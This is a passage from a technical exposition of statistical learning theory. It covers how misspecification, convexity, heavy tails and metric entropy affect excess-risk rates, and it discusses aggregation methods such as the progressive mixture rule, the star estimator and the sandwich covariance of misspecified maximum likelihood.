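Let the class contain only the constants +1 and −1, and let Y be +1 or −1 with a mean δ close to zero. A constant c has risk Var(Y) + (c − δ)², so the two risks differ by 4|δ|, and the better constant has the same sign as δ. Finding that sign is the biased-coin problem of the previous section, which takes about 1/δ² examples. With n examples and |δ| = 1/√n, every proper learner has a substantial chance of choosing wrongly for at least one of the two signs, so its worst-case expected excess risk is of order 1/√n. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a learner that chooses the more frequent value of Y picks the wrong constant about 16% of the time. Each such error adds 0.04 to the risk, so the expected excess risk is about 0.006.

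An improper learner can predict 0, the average of the two constants. Its risk is 1, while the better constant has a risk of 1.98, so the excess risk is −0.98. Always predicting 0 would do badly if δ were close to 1, because the constant +1 would then be almost perfect. Predicting the average of the observed outcomes works in both cases, because its expected risk is at most 1/n above that of the best constant of any value, and therefore also of the better of the two.

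The variance argument fails here because two hypotheses can have almost the same risk and still make opposite predictions everywhere. The loss difference between the two constants is 4Y. Its second moment is 16 for every δ, while the absolute value of its mean is only 4|δ|.

In a well-specified problem g equals f*, so the cross term in the expansion is zero and the excess risk is ‖f − f*‖², whether or not the class is convex. For a simple class with bounded losses, the slow rate therefore occurs only when the problem is misspecified and the class is non-convex. *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm* (Mendelson, 2008) shows that misspecification can slow ERM even without noise. The construction starts from a target function with two or more equally good approximations in the class and moves it a distance of order 1/√n towards one of them. For example, if the original target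 is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, the new target has a mean of about 1/√n, and ERM picks the wrong constant whenever the sample contains too many inputs from the second half.

The difficult target changes with n. For a fixed δ, the second moment of the loss difference is 4/|δ| times its mean, so the fast-rate argument applies with a constant that grows as δ approaches zero. Mendelson gives a general version, in which the constant depends on how far the target is from any function with several best approximations in the class. *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* had earlier proved fast rates in non-convex classes for "most" targets.

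Lee and colleagues stated in 1998 that proper learners, which are confined to their class, need on the order of 1/ε² examples if the closure of the class is not convex. Their proof needed a bounded target with two best approximations in the class, and their argument that one always exists contained an error. In *Correction to “The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss”*, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008) kept the result for finite-dimensional classes and for classes that are non-convex even when restricted to some finite set of inputs. These cases include all the examples in the original paper, such as sums of a fixed number of threshold functions, a simple kind of neural network. Whenever a bounded target with two best approximations exists, the 1/√n lower bound holds for every proper learner, however small the class.

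### The variance condition

The relation between the variance and the mean of the loss difference matters for any loss. The Bernstein condition, which Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson formulated in 2006, requires constants B and β, with β between 0 and 1, such that

E[(loss of f − loss of f*)²] ≤ B (R(f) − R(f*))^β for every f in the class.

The rate follows from the same comparison of mean and standard deviation. A hypothesis with excess risk r can beat f* on the sample only if r is no larger than a few times √(B r^β/n). Solving for r gives a rate of

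n^(−1/(2−β))

for simple classes, such as finite classes and those of finite VC dimension, up to logarithms. A convex class with bounded squared loss has β = 1 and a rate of 1/n. The two-constant class has no better uniform exponent than β = 0, which any bounded loss satisfies trivially and which gives 1/√n.

Tsybakov's noise condition from the previous section is the special case β = α/(1 + α) for classes that contain the best possible classifier. The Bernstein condition does not require the class to contain that classifier, so it can hold in a misspecified class. Intermediate exponents can also come from the loss. For noiseless targets and the loss |f − g|^p, Mendelson reports β as the smaller of p/2 and 2/p, provided the target is not too close to functions with several best approximations. This gives β = ½ for the fourth-power loss, which is so flat near zero that functions some distance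 apart can have almost the same risk.

### The central condition

Bounding the variance restricts large loss differences in both directions, although only one direction can mislead a learner. It does no harm if a bad hypothesis occasionally has a huge loss. The danger is that it looks better than f* on the sample. van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, therefore studied a one-sided requirement, which they call the central condition. For some η > 0 (no longer a failure probability here),

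E[exp(η(loss of f* − loss of f))] ≤ 1 for every f in the class.

For independent examples, these expectations multiply. By Markov's inequality, the probability that f's total loss on the sample is at least A lower than f*'s is then at most e^(−ηA), whatever the sample size.

Under log-loss with η = 1, the exponential is a ratio of probabilities, and the condition becomes

E_P[P_θ(Y)/P_θ*(Y)] ≤ 1.

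If the model is well-specified, P_θ* equals P. The expectation is then the sum of P(y) · P_θ(y)/P(y) over the possible outcomes. This simplifies to the sum of P_θ(y), which is at most 1. A well-specified model therefore satisfies the central condition whatever its shape.

A misspecified model also satisfies it if the set of distributions is convex, a result that van Erven and colleagues credit to Jonathan Li (1999). The proof resembles the projection argument. Mixing a little of P_θ into P_θ* cannot lower the expected log-loss, so the derivative of that loss when the mixing starts, 1 − E_P[P_θ/P_θ*], cannot be negative, and the expectation is at most 1. In the earlier example of a true coin at 0.9 and permitted coins from 0.25 to 0.75, the expectation is 0.4 + 0.8θ, which rises to 1 at the boundary θ = 0.75.

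In the log-loss version of the two-constants example, only coins with heads probability 0.25 and 0.75 are available, so the class is no longer convex. If the true probability of heads is ½ + γ for small positive γ, the condition holds only if η is below about 3.6γ. For a fair coin (γ = 0), no positive η works.

A third condition brings out the role of convexity. It requires that

R(f*) ≤ E[−(1/η) ln (average of exp(−η · loss of f))]

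for every way of weighting the hypotheses in the average. Under log-loss with η = 1, the right-hand side is the risk of a mixture of distributions, so the condition means that no mixture predicts better than the best single member. In the two-coin example the even mixture does, because it forecasts ½. Van Erven and colleagues proved that this mixture condition is equivalent to the central condition for a fixed η whenever some member of the class attains the lowest risk.

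### When the two conditions agree

For bounded losses, the Bernstein and central conditions are nearly the same. If D is again the loss of f minus that of f*, then for small η

ln E[exp(−ηD)] ≈ −ηE[D] + (η²/2)Var(D).

This is at most zero when η is no larger than 2E[D]/Var(D). A Bernstein condition with β = 1 keeps that ratio above a positive constant, so a fixed η works. For β below 1, van Erven and colleagues relaxed the central condition by replacing the 1 on its right-hand side with e^(ηε) and letting η shrink in proportion to ε^(1−β). They proved that the relaxed condition and the Bernstein condition imply each other, up to constants, and that both give the rate n^(−1/(2−β)).

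For unbounded losses, the central condition and the variance condition can each hold without the other. For example, suppose the model contains all normal distributions with variance 1, the loss is log-loss, and the true mean is 0. The model is well-specified, so the central condition holds with η = 1, and the sample mean has an expected excess risk of exactly 1/(2n). But for the hypothesis with mean μ, the loss difference has second moment μ² + μ⁴/4 and mean μ²/2. The ratio grows without limit as μ moves away from zero, so no constant B satisfies the variance condition with β = 1. ERM still does well because the hypotheses that violate the condition, those with large |μ|, have such high risk that it easily avoids them.

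The opposite happens under squared loss when outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the class consists of all constant predictions between −1 and 1, and the density of Y falls off like 1/y⁶. The exponential in the central condition then has an infinite expectation for every η. But the fourth moment of Y is finite, so the class still satisfies the Bernstein condition with β = 1.

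Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, add a "witness" condition to the central condition to handle unbounded losses. The central condition limits how often a bad hypothesis looks good, but it allows a hypothesis whose entire excess risk comes from an enormous loss on extremely rare examples, and such a hypothesis can look good on almost every sample. The witness condition rules this out by requiring a fixed share of each hypothesis's excess risk to come from examples on which its excess loss stays below a fixed limit. Under both conditions, ERM has a fast rate for unbounded losses in simple classes, up to logarithmic factors. The Bernstein condition implies a version of the witness condition, and this version is simplest when β = 1.

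Unlike the relaxed central condition, the relaxed mixture condition can hold under heavy tails. Grünwald and Mehta proved that it gives the same rates in expectation, again assuming the witness condition. For non-negative losses, the witness condition and a finite second moment for f*'s loss are enough to give the slow rate in simple classes.

Under squared loss, a simpler test for a fast rate is whether f* would remain the best hypothesis if the class were enlarged to its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. Grünwald and Mehta call this condition "convex luckiness". When it holds, the projection argument works without change, since it needs only that no point between f* and f has a lower risk than f*. Convex classes and well-specified classes always meet this condition. For bounded losses, van Erven and colleagues conclude that improper learners have no advantage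 in the rate when it holds.

### Averaging the hypotheses

When some average does beat f*, a proper learner can be stuck with the slow rate. In Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, the setting is a list of M prediction functions with values in [−1, 1], and the learner has to do as well as the best of them. For a suitable list, every learner that must output one of the M functions has an expected excess risk of at least

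√(⌊log₂ M⌋/(4n))

on some distribution, as long as this is below 1. The brackets mean rounding down. With M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.015. An improper learner can reach a rate of (ln M)/n, and Alexandre Tsybakov proved that no learner can improve on this order in general.

The obvious improper learner, ERM over the whole convex hull, competes with the best weighted average instead of the best single function, which is a harder task. When M is well above √n, the optimal rate for that task is about √(ln(1 + M/√n)/n). Ignoring constants, this is 0.015 in the same example, compared with 0.0007 for (ln M)/n. The learner should therefore output an average without trying to find the best one.

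Exponential weighting does this in four steps, a procedure known as the progressive mixture rule:

1. Give each of the M functions the same weight.
2. After i examples, make each function's weight proportional to exp(−η × its total loss so far).
3. Let h_i be the weighted average of the functions under these weights, for every i from 0 to n.
4. Output the plain average of h_0, h_1, …, h_n.

The proof tracks W_i, the average of exp(−η × total loss) over the M functions after i examples. For outcomes and predictions in [−1, 1] and η at most 1/8, exp(−η(y − a)²) is a concave function of the prediction a, a property called exp-concavity. The loss of h_i on the next example is therefore at most −(1/η) ln(W_{i+1}/W_i). Adding these bounds over n + 1 examples cancels every term but the first and last, and the best function contributes at least a 1/M share of the final average. The total loss of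 the h_i is thus at most the best function's total loss plus (ln M)/η. Each h_i faces an example it has not yet seen, so its expected loss equals its risk, and averaging the h_i cannot raise the risk above their average. Hence

expected excess risk ≤ (ln M)/(η(n + 1)).

With η = 1/8, M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.0055, which is lower than any proper learner can guarantee. A variant that combines the weighted functions differently allows η = 1/2 and lowers the bound to 0.0014. Neither bound requires the class to be well-specified or f* to be unique. Andrew Barron introduced this way of averaging a sequence of estimators for density estimation, and Olivier Catoni and Yuhong Yang separately applied it to this problem.

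### Fast on average, slow on some samples

An improper learner with a small expected excess risk can still do badly on many samples. For a proper learner, excess risk is never negative, so if its expected value is 1/n, it exceeds 10/n on at most a tenth of samples. An improper learner can beat f*, so negative excess risk on some samples can offset positive excess risk on others. For example, if its excess risk were 0.02 on 96% of samples and −0.48 on the rest, the average would be zero.

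Audibert, in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, found a milder form of this problem with the constants +1 and −1. After i examples, the weight on +1 is

1/(1 + exp(−4ηS_i)),

where S_i is the number of +1 outcomes so far minus the number of −1 outcomes. With η = 1/8, a lead of 20 for the −1 outcomes reduces this weight to about 0.00005. Suppose that the true mean is slightly positive, but the sample opens with a run of −1s whose lead lasts to the end. Nearly every h_i is then close to −1, and so is their average, although +1 is the better constant.

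Audibert chose a mean of order √((ln n)/n) and showed that, for some constant c above ½, such a sample occurs with probability at least n^(−c) and gives an excess risk of the same order as the mean. Because c exceeds ½, these samples add less than order 1/n to the expected excess risk, so the fast rate still holds on average. But the rule's excess risk can't be of order ln(1/q)/n with probability 1 − q, because that would make an excess this large exponentially rare. Audibert gives banking as an example where the difference matters, since a bank has to set money aside for possible losses as well as average ones.

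A common way to make a learner more reliable is to train it on several parts of the data and select the result that performs best on a held-out part. This requires each run to have a good chance of success, which a small expected excess risk does not ensure for an improper learner.

Audibert's star estimator solves the problem with two rounds of ERM:

1. Find the function f̂ with the lowest empirical risk among the M functions.
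2. For each function f_j in the list, form the segment of all weighted averages of f̂ and f_j.
3. Output the function with the lowest empirical risk on any of these segments.

The segments all start at f̂ and form a star. In the two-constant problem there is one segment, from −1 to 1, and the estimator outputs the average of the observed outcomes.

The method works because of the curvature of squared loss. For any two functions,

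R((f + h)/2) = ½R(f) + ½R(h) − ¼‖f − h‖².

If f̂ is close to f*, their loss difference has a small variance and the sample can tell them apart. If they are far apart but have nearly the same risk, their midpoint is much better than either. For outcomes and predictions in [−B, B], Audibert proved that the star estimator's excess risk is at most

200B² ln(3M(M − 1)/q)/n

with probability at least 1 − q. The estimator does not need to know B. The constant is large, and with B = 1, M = 1,000, n = 10,000 and q = 0.01 the bound is 0.39.

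Exponential weighting can also use this curvature. van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, changed only the loss that determines the weights. At each step, they score a function f by the loss of the midpoint between f's prediction and the learner's current prediction. A fast-rate bound then needs to absorb random variation in the loss difference between the learner and f*. The midpoint's advantage grows with the square of that difference, which is enough to cancel the variation. For squared loss on [−1, 1], their general theorem gives an excess risk of at most

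(16 ln M + 64 ln(1/q))/n

with probability at least 1 − q. In the same example this is about 0.04, roughly a tenth of the star estimator's bound.

The result covers every exp-concave loss, provided the loss differences are bounded. For logistic regression, it gives a high-probability guarantee that earlier work had claimed using an invalid selection argument. This difficulty does not arise for learners that stay inside a convex class. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) gives high-probability bounds of order (ln n)/n for ERM and for averages of online predictors with logarithmic regret.

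### Heavy tails

These high-probability bounds assume bounded losses or loss differences. Audibert also studied what happens when the M functions stay within [−1, 1] but the outcomes may be far larger, with only E|Y|^s known to be finite for some s of at least 2. With a suitable η, the progressive mixture rule has an expected excess risk of order

((ln M)/n)^(s/(s+2)),

and no learner can improve on this exponent for all such distributions. For s = 2 the rate is about 1/√n, for s = 4 it is n^(−2/3), and it approaches 1/n as s grows. Heavy tails can thus slow learning under squared loss even when the learner may average.

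Grünwald and Mehta obtained the same exponent, s/(s + 2), for ERM in simple classes, up to logarithms. They assumed convex luckiness and a limit on E[Y²] at every input, which prevents the largest outcomes from concentrating on a few rare inputs. Under these stronger assumptions, the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and the exponent can be improved. A randomised algorithm of Audibert's, which outputs one function chosen at random from a sequence of earlier choices, reaches 1/n in expectation, but it is computationally intractable for most infinite classes. It is not known whether ERM also reaches 1/n under these assumptions. Without convex luckiness, Grünwald and Mehta's guarantee for ERM no longer holds, while averaging keeps its exponent.

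For convex classes, Mendelson's *Learning without Concentration* (2014) analyses ERM without assuming bounded outcomes or predictions. Its small-ball assumption requires any two functions in the class to differ by at least a fixed fraction of their overall distance on at least a fixed share of inputs. The empirical loss difference between f and f* contains the average of (f − f*)². Because no term in this average is negative, a fixed share of sizeable terms keeps it large, and extreme values can only increase it. The analysis therefore does not need the average to be close to its expected value, and it extends to other convex losses.

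Heavy tails can make ERM unreliable even when its expected risk is good, because a single extreme outcome can change the empirical risk a lot. Grünwald and Mehta point to estimators based on medians of means as a remedy. In the simplest version, the learner splits the sample into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the averages, so a few extreme outcomes can distort only a few of the averages.

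## Very large classes: when misspecification changes the exponent

In the results so far, which cover simple classes such as finite lists and classes of finite VC dimension, misspecification slows learning under squared loss only when the class is non-convex and the learner must stay inside it. Many problems call for much larger classes, such as all functions satisfying a smoothness condition. If the class is large enough, misspecification can lower the exponent for every learner, even when the class is convex.

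### Metric entropy

The distance between two functions here is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions. A class with infinitely many functions can often be covered by finitely many balls of radius ε, so that every function in the class lies within ε of the centre of some ball. The metric entropy at scale ε is the logarithm of the smallest number of balls needed. This is roughly the amount of information required to specify a function in the class to within ε.

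Take functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, with bounded values and bounded slopes. Divide the input space into cubes of side ε, of which there are about ε^(−d). The function changes by at most about ε within a cube, so one rounded value describes it there. Neighbouring cubes have similar values, which leaves only a few possibilities for each new cube, and the entropy is therefore proportional to the number of cubes. If the functions have k bounded derivatives, a short polynomial can describe them on larger cubes of side ε^(1/k). The entropy then grows as

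ε^(−p), with p = d/k.

For functions with bounded slope, p = 1 when there is one input, so halving ε doubles the entropy, and p = 3 when there are three inputs, so halving ε multiplies the entropy by eight. A class with v parameters has an entropy of about v ln(1/ε), which grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε.

### The threshold at p = 2

*Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov, 2013) compares two quantities for squared loss, with outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case expected excess risk any learner can achieve when the class contains g, the mean of Y at each input. The minimax regret is the same quantity when the data may come from any distribution. Despite its name, it is an excess risk on one new example, not a total over a sequence.

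If the entropy grows no faster than ε^(−p), a single estimator gives these guarantees, up to constants:

| | p below 2 | p above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified | n^(−2/(2+p)) | n^(−2/(2+p)) |
| Misspecified | n^(−2/(2+p)) | n^(−1/p) |

At p = 2, the misspecified rate is 1/√n with an extra logarithm. With a million examples, both rates are 0.0001 at p = 1, but at p = 3 the well-specified rate is about 0.004 and the misspecified rate is 0.01. Reaching 0.004 at the misspecified rate would take about 16 million examples. For smooth functions, the threshold is k = d/2, so misspecification changes the exponent only when the number of bounded derivatives (k) is less than half the number of inputs (d).

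Rakhlin and colleagues proved that, for p above 2, the excess risk stays at the well-specified rate as long as the approximation error is no larger than that rate. Above that, the bound grows in proportion to the approximation error until it reaches n^(−1/p). The estimator does not require the approximation error as an input. With p = 3 and a million examples, an approximation error of 0.001 leaves the bound at 0.004, an error of 0.006 raises it to 0.006, and any error above 0.01 gives 0.01.

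### An estimator in three steps

The estimator divides its data into three parts of n examples each and sets ε = n^(−1/(2+p)).

1. Use the inputs in the first part to cover the class with balls of radius ε, and assign each function to its nearest centre. This divides the class into cells.
2. Find the function in each cell with the lowest empirical risk on the second part.
3. Combine these winners on the third part with an aggregation method such as Audibert's star estimator.

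With N cells, the third step adds a term of about (ln N)/n. Since ln N is about ε^(−p), this term equals n^(−2/(2+p)) for every p. The threshold therefore comes from the second step.

Within a cell, chance differences between functions can lead ERM to choose a worse one. Functions that differ by about ρ contribute an error of about ρ√(ρ^(−p)/n), or ρ^(1−p/2)/√n. If p is below 2, this contribution shrinks with ρ, so the largest differences contribute most, and confining the search to a small cell reduces the error. With p = 1 and a million examples, ε is 0.01 and the error within a cell is about 0.0001, compared with 0.001 for a search of the whole class.

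If p is above 2, the contribution grows as ρ shrinks. The finest differences matter most, and a small cell contains as many of them as a large one. The learner can ignore differences below some scale ρ, but in a misspecified model this can increase the excess risk by as much as order ρ. Balancing this increase against the contribution at scale ρ gives ρ = n^(−1/p). In a well-specified model, the excess risk is the squared distance from the truth, so ignoring differences of size ε adds only ε². Any function in the right cell is then accurate enough, so the well-specified rate has no threshold at p = 2.

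This difference between ε and ε² also explains why the second step is necessary. A simpler method that averages the centres of the cells directly attains the best rate in a well-specified model, but when the truth is outside the class, even the best centre can have excess risk of order ε. Up to logarithms, the guarantee is then no better than n^(−1/(p+1)). With a million examples, this is about 0.001 for p = 1 and 0.03 for p = 3.

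The three-step method also works for small classes of any shape. For a class with v parameters, it gives an excess risk of order (v/n) ln(en/v), and for some classes no learner can improve on this, even when the model is well-specified. But the method is impractical. With p = 1, a million examples and constants equal to 1, it would have to search about e^100 cells.

### What the lower bound covers

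To prove that misspecification can slow every learner, Rakhlin and colleagues used a convex class. They numbered the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let a hypothesis assign to input j any value within ½j^(−1/p) of ½, whatever its values elsewhere. Only the first ε^(−p) or so inputs allow deviations from ½ larger than ε, so the entropy grows no faster than ε^(−p). They then drew inputs uniformly from the first d and let a fair coin decide whether the mean of Y at each input is ¾ or ¼.

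The best hypothesis predicts on the correct side of ½ at every input. Moving the prediction from ½ by a small amount t in the right direction reduces the squared error by about t/2. If the mean were only t away from ½, and therefore inside the class, the same move would reduce the error by only t². Misspecification thus makes small differences between hypotheses affect the error much more. Since the best hypothesis can differ from ½ by at least ½d^(−1/p) at every input, it improves on the squared error of always predicting ½ by an amount of order d^(−1/p).

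A learner cannot match this advantage at inputs that are missing from its sample, because it has no information about which side is correct. An improper learner can compensate at the inputs it has seen by predicting values closer to ¾ or ¼ than the class allows. The proof therefore sets d to about 2n^(p/(p−1)), so that the sample contains only a small share of the inputs. The resulting bound is that, for this class, for every p of at least 2 and for every learner, proper or improper, some distribution gives an expected excess risk of at least a constant times

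n^(−1/(p−1)).

This lower bound decays more slowly than the well-specified rate only when p is above 4. With p = 5 and a million examples, the well-specified rate is about 0.019, the lower bound is 0.032 and the upper bound is 0.063, all up to constants. With p = 3, the lower bound is only 0.001, below the well-specified rate of 0.004, so it does not establish a gap. Rakhlin and colleagues also state, without proof, that the same lower bound holds up to logarithmic factors for every class whose entropy grows at least as fast as ε^(−p).

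The result is stronger for proper learners. They cannot beat the best hypothesis at the inputs they have seen, so d = 2n is enough to force an excess risk of order n^(−1/p). This matches the upper bound and shows that the slowdown starts at p = 2 for these learners. Rakhlin and colleagues left open whether the same bound holds for improper learners.

### Empirical risk minimisation

For a misspecified class of any shape, ERM is guaranteed a rate of 1/√n when p is below 2 and n^(−1/p) when p is above 2. This matches the three-step estimator's guarantee for very large classes but is worse for smaller ones. If the class is convex and p is below 2, ERM also attains n^(−2/(2+p)), a result that Rakhlin and colleagues credit to Vladimir Koltchinskii. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (2021) notes that neither ERM nor aggregation alone is optimal for every misspecified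 class.

ERM can also slow down above p = 2 when the model is well-specified. *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) credits Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart with showing in 1993 that ERM attains the best well-specified rate when p is below 2. Above 2, its error may shrink only as n^(−1/p), even though other learners reach n^(−2/(2+p)). *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) attributes the slower rate mainly to the estimator's bias, or systematic error, rather than to random variation between samples. Observing the slower rate with ERM therefore does not establish that the model is misspecified.

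Some large classes do not have this problem. One is the class of functions of d inputs that never decrease when an input increases. For d of at least 3, its entropy exponent is p = 2(d − 1), yet ERM attains the best well-specified rate, which is n^(−1/d) for the squared error. With three inputs and a million examples, this rate is 0.01, while n^(−1/p) would be 0.03. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) proves similar results for other classes built from sets, including some in classification. *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2023) shows more generally that, under its assumptions, ERM attains the best worst-case rate for at least one target in the class, though it can fail to do so for others.

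Work on well-specified regression has since moved from global to local entropy, which counts how many well-separated functions fit inside a small part of the class. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) credits Prasadan and Neykov (2025) with using local entropy to characterise the minimax risk under Gaussian noise when the truth lies in a bounded star-shaped class. A star-shaped class contains the whole line segment from some central function to each of its members, so every convex class is star-shaped.

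### Online regression and log-loss

The same threshold appears when an opponent chooses the data. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, studied squared loss with inputs and outcomes that may depend on everything so far. They replaced metric entropy with sequential entropy. The inputs form a tree, where each input depends on earlier outcomes, and the cover must approximate every function along every path. If sequential entropy grows as ε^(−p), the worst-case regret per round is of order n^(−2/(2+p)) for p below 2 and n^(−1/p) for p above 2.

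When sequential entropy and ordinary entropy grow at the same rate, the exponent is therefore no worse against an opponent than with misspecified i.i.d. data. The two rates can differ, as they do for the cutoffs from the first section, which are easy to learn only when the inputs arrive at random. Rakhlin and Sridharan also explain the threshold by the shape of the loss. Above p = 2, the curvature of squared loss no longer helps, and a learner can replace the loss with a linear approximation without worsening the rate.

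For p of at least 2, their lower bound of n^(−1/p) holds up to logarithmic factors for every bounded class and every learner, including improper ones. The bound does not settle the open question about i.i.d. data, because the opponent controls the sequence. For p below 2, they proved the lower bound only after slightly modifying the class. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity*, proved it without the modification. Both proofs let outcomes fall well outside the range of the functions in the class. Jia and colleagues call this an atypical form of misspecification and know of no general proof that avoids it.

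Log-loss needs a different measure of distance because it can change sharply when probabilities are close to zero. Forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.01 differ by less than 0.01, yet their log-losses differ by 4.6 nats if the event happens. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, compare the square roots of the probabilities instead, which are 0.01 and 0.1 in this example. If the resulting sequential entropy grows as ε^(−p), the total worst-case regret over n rounds is at most of order

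n^(p/(p+2)) for p up to 2, and n^((p−1)/p) for p above 2,

up to logarithms. Dividing by n gives the same exponents as for squared loss. When an opponent chooses the inputs as well as the outcomes, the bound is tight for every class with p up to 2. Above 2 it is tight for classes whose probabilities all lie between 7/16 and 9/16, but other classes may do better.

*Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (Bilodeau, Foster and Roy, 2020) earlier gave a total regret of order n^(p/(p+1)), where p is the exponent of ordinary sequential entropy. For forecasts that are a bounded-slope function of one input, ordinary entropy has p = 1 and square-root entropy has an exponent of at most 2, so both approaches give a total regret of about √n. Over a million rounds this is about 0.001 per round, compared with 0.0001 for squared loss on the same kind of function. Log-loss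 differs from squared loss here because of forecasts near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability can change log-loss greatly.

The square-root entropy bound is not tight for every class. Renewal processes, in which the waiting times between events are independent, have a worst-case regret of order √n. Jia and colleagues show that the square-root entropy of this class is at least of order n, so the bound is useless for it.

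### Exponents and learning curves

A worst-case exponent does not predict the learning curve of a particular network. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 input values. For functions of that many inputs with two bounded derivatives, p is 1,536, and n^(−1/p) is still 0.99 after a million examples. Halving it would take 2^1,536 times as many examples. Networks nevertheless learn to classify such pictures accurately from tens of thousands of examples, because the rules they need are far more regular than the hardest function in that class. Barron's bounds for neural networks, which we discuss in a later section, avoid this dependence on dimension by restricting the functions in a different way.

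As in classification, the hardest distribution changes with the sample size. In the lower bound above, the number of inputs d grows faster than n, so most inputs are new to the learner at every sample size. A network usually trains on a single distribution, where its error can fall much faster. For classification when the class contains a perfect hypothesis, Hanneke and Moran give an exponential rate if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, and a 1/n rate if it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree.

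Measured learning curves also include noise and approximation error. If these add up to 0.1, halving an excess risk of 0.01 reduces the measured error by less than 5%. Enlarging the network as the data grow also changes the curve, because it changes both the approximation error and the hypothesis class.

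## Maximum likelihood in a wrong parametric model

A parametric model describes each distribution in its class with a fixed number of parameters, d. A normal distribution with an unknown mean has one parameter, and a logistic regression has one coefficient per input variable. These classes are small enough that the excess risk of maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit them, normally falls as 1/n eventually, whether or not the model contains the true distribution. Misspecification does change the constant, which in logistic regression can be so large that the 1/n rate appears only after billions of examples.

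### What the estimate approaches

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter vector θ̂ that gives the sample the highest probability. This is empirical risk minimisation under log-loss, because θ̂ also minimises the average log-loss on the sample. As the sample size n grows, the average log-loss of each hypothesis approaches its expected value. If a single θ* has the lowest expected log-loss, under mild conditions θ̂ approaches θ*, the KL projection of the truth onto the class. The classic treatments of this case are by Peter Huber (1967) and Halbert White (1982).

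The projection can match some features of the true distribution and miss others. Suppose someone fits a normal distribution, with unknown mean and variance, to incomes. The estimates approach the true mean and variance even though incomes are skewed, but the fitted distribution may give negative incomes a noticeable probability.

Two d × d matrices determine how far θ̂ typically is from θ*. Write ℓ(θ) for the log-loss −log p_θ(Y) on one example, ∇ℓ for its gradient (the vector of first derivatives) and ∇²ℓ for the matrix of second derivatives. Then

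J = E_P[∇²ℓ(θ*)] and K = E_P[∇ℓ(θ*) ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀ].

J is the expected curvature of the log-loss, so it measures how quickly the risk rises as θ moves away from θ*. The gradient at θ* has mean zero because θ* minimises the risk. K is therefore the covariance of the gradient and measures how much the gradient varies between examples.

At θ̂ the average gradient over the sample is zero. Expanding it around θ* gives

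0 ≈ (average gradient at θ*) + J(θ̂ − θ*).

The average gradient at θ* has covariance K/n. Solving for θ̂ − θ*, we find that the estimate has approximately a normal distribution around θ*, with covariance

J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because K sits between two copies of J⁻¹.

In a well-specified model, J and K are equal. To see why, take a single parameter, write p for p_θ(y), and use primes for derivatives with respect to θ. Differentiating −log p twice gives

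ℓ″ = (p′/p)² − p″/p.

The first term on the right is the squared gradient, so taking expectations at θ* gives J = K − E_P[p″/p]. If P is p_θ*, the last expectation is the sum of p″ over all outcomes. This sum is zero because it is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1. J and K are then both equal to the Fisher information, and the sandwich simplifies to J⁻¹/n. If P is some other distribution, the outcomes have different weights and the terms need not cancel.

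### A normal model with the wrong variance

Suppose the model contains all normal distributions with variance 1, and the data have variance 9. The log-loss is ½(y − θ)² plus a constant, so θ* is the true mean and θ̂ is the sample average. The second derivative is always 1, so J = 1. The gradient is θ − y, which has variance 9 at θ*, so K = 9.

The sandwich formula correctly gives the sample average a variance of 9/n, while the usual formula J⁻¹/n gives 1/n. With 100 observations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1 instead of 0.3, so a nominal 95% confidence interval based on it contains the true mean only about 49% of the time.

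White proposed comparing estimates of the two matrices as a test of the model. A clear difference between them is evidence of misspecification, but agreement does not show that the model is right. For example, if the data were heavily skewed but had variance 1, J and K would both be 1.

### The cost of predicting with the estimate

The plug-in predictor forecasts new outcomes with p_θ̂, as if the estimate were the truth. Near θ*, its excess risk is approximately

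½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ*).

Averaging over samples with the sandwich covariance gives

expected excess risk ≈ tr(J⁻¹K)/(2n),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a well-specified model J⁻¹K is the identity matrix, whose trace is d, and the excess risk is d/(2n). Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, call tr(J⁻¹K) the effective dimension, since it takes the place of the number of parameters.

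In the normal example the effective dimension is 9. The excess risk is exactly 9/(2n) for every n, because the log-loss is quadratic in the mean. With 100 observations this is 0.045 nats, compared with 0.005 if the data had variance 1. No other proper learner can guarantee less. A proper learner must forecast with a normal distribution of variance 1, so it can only choose the mean, and no estimate of the mean of normal data has a smaller worst-case squared error than the sample average.

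The approximation error is much larger than either figure. If the data are normal with variance 9, it is ½(9 − 1 − ln 9), or about 2.9 nats per observation. Making the variance a second parameter would remove this error and help far more than a better estimate of the mean.

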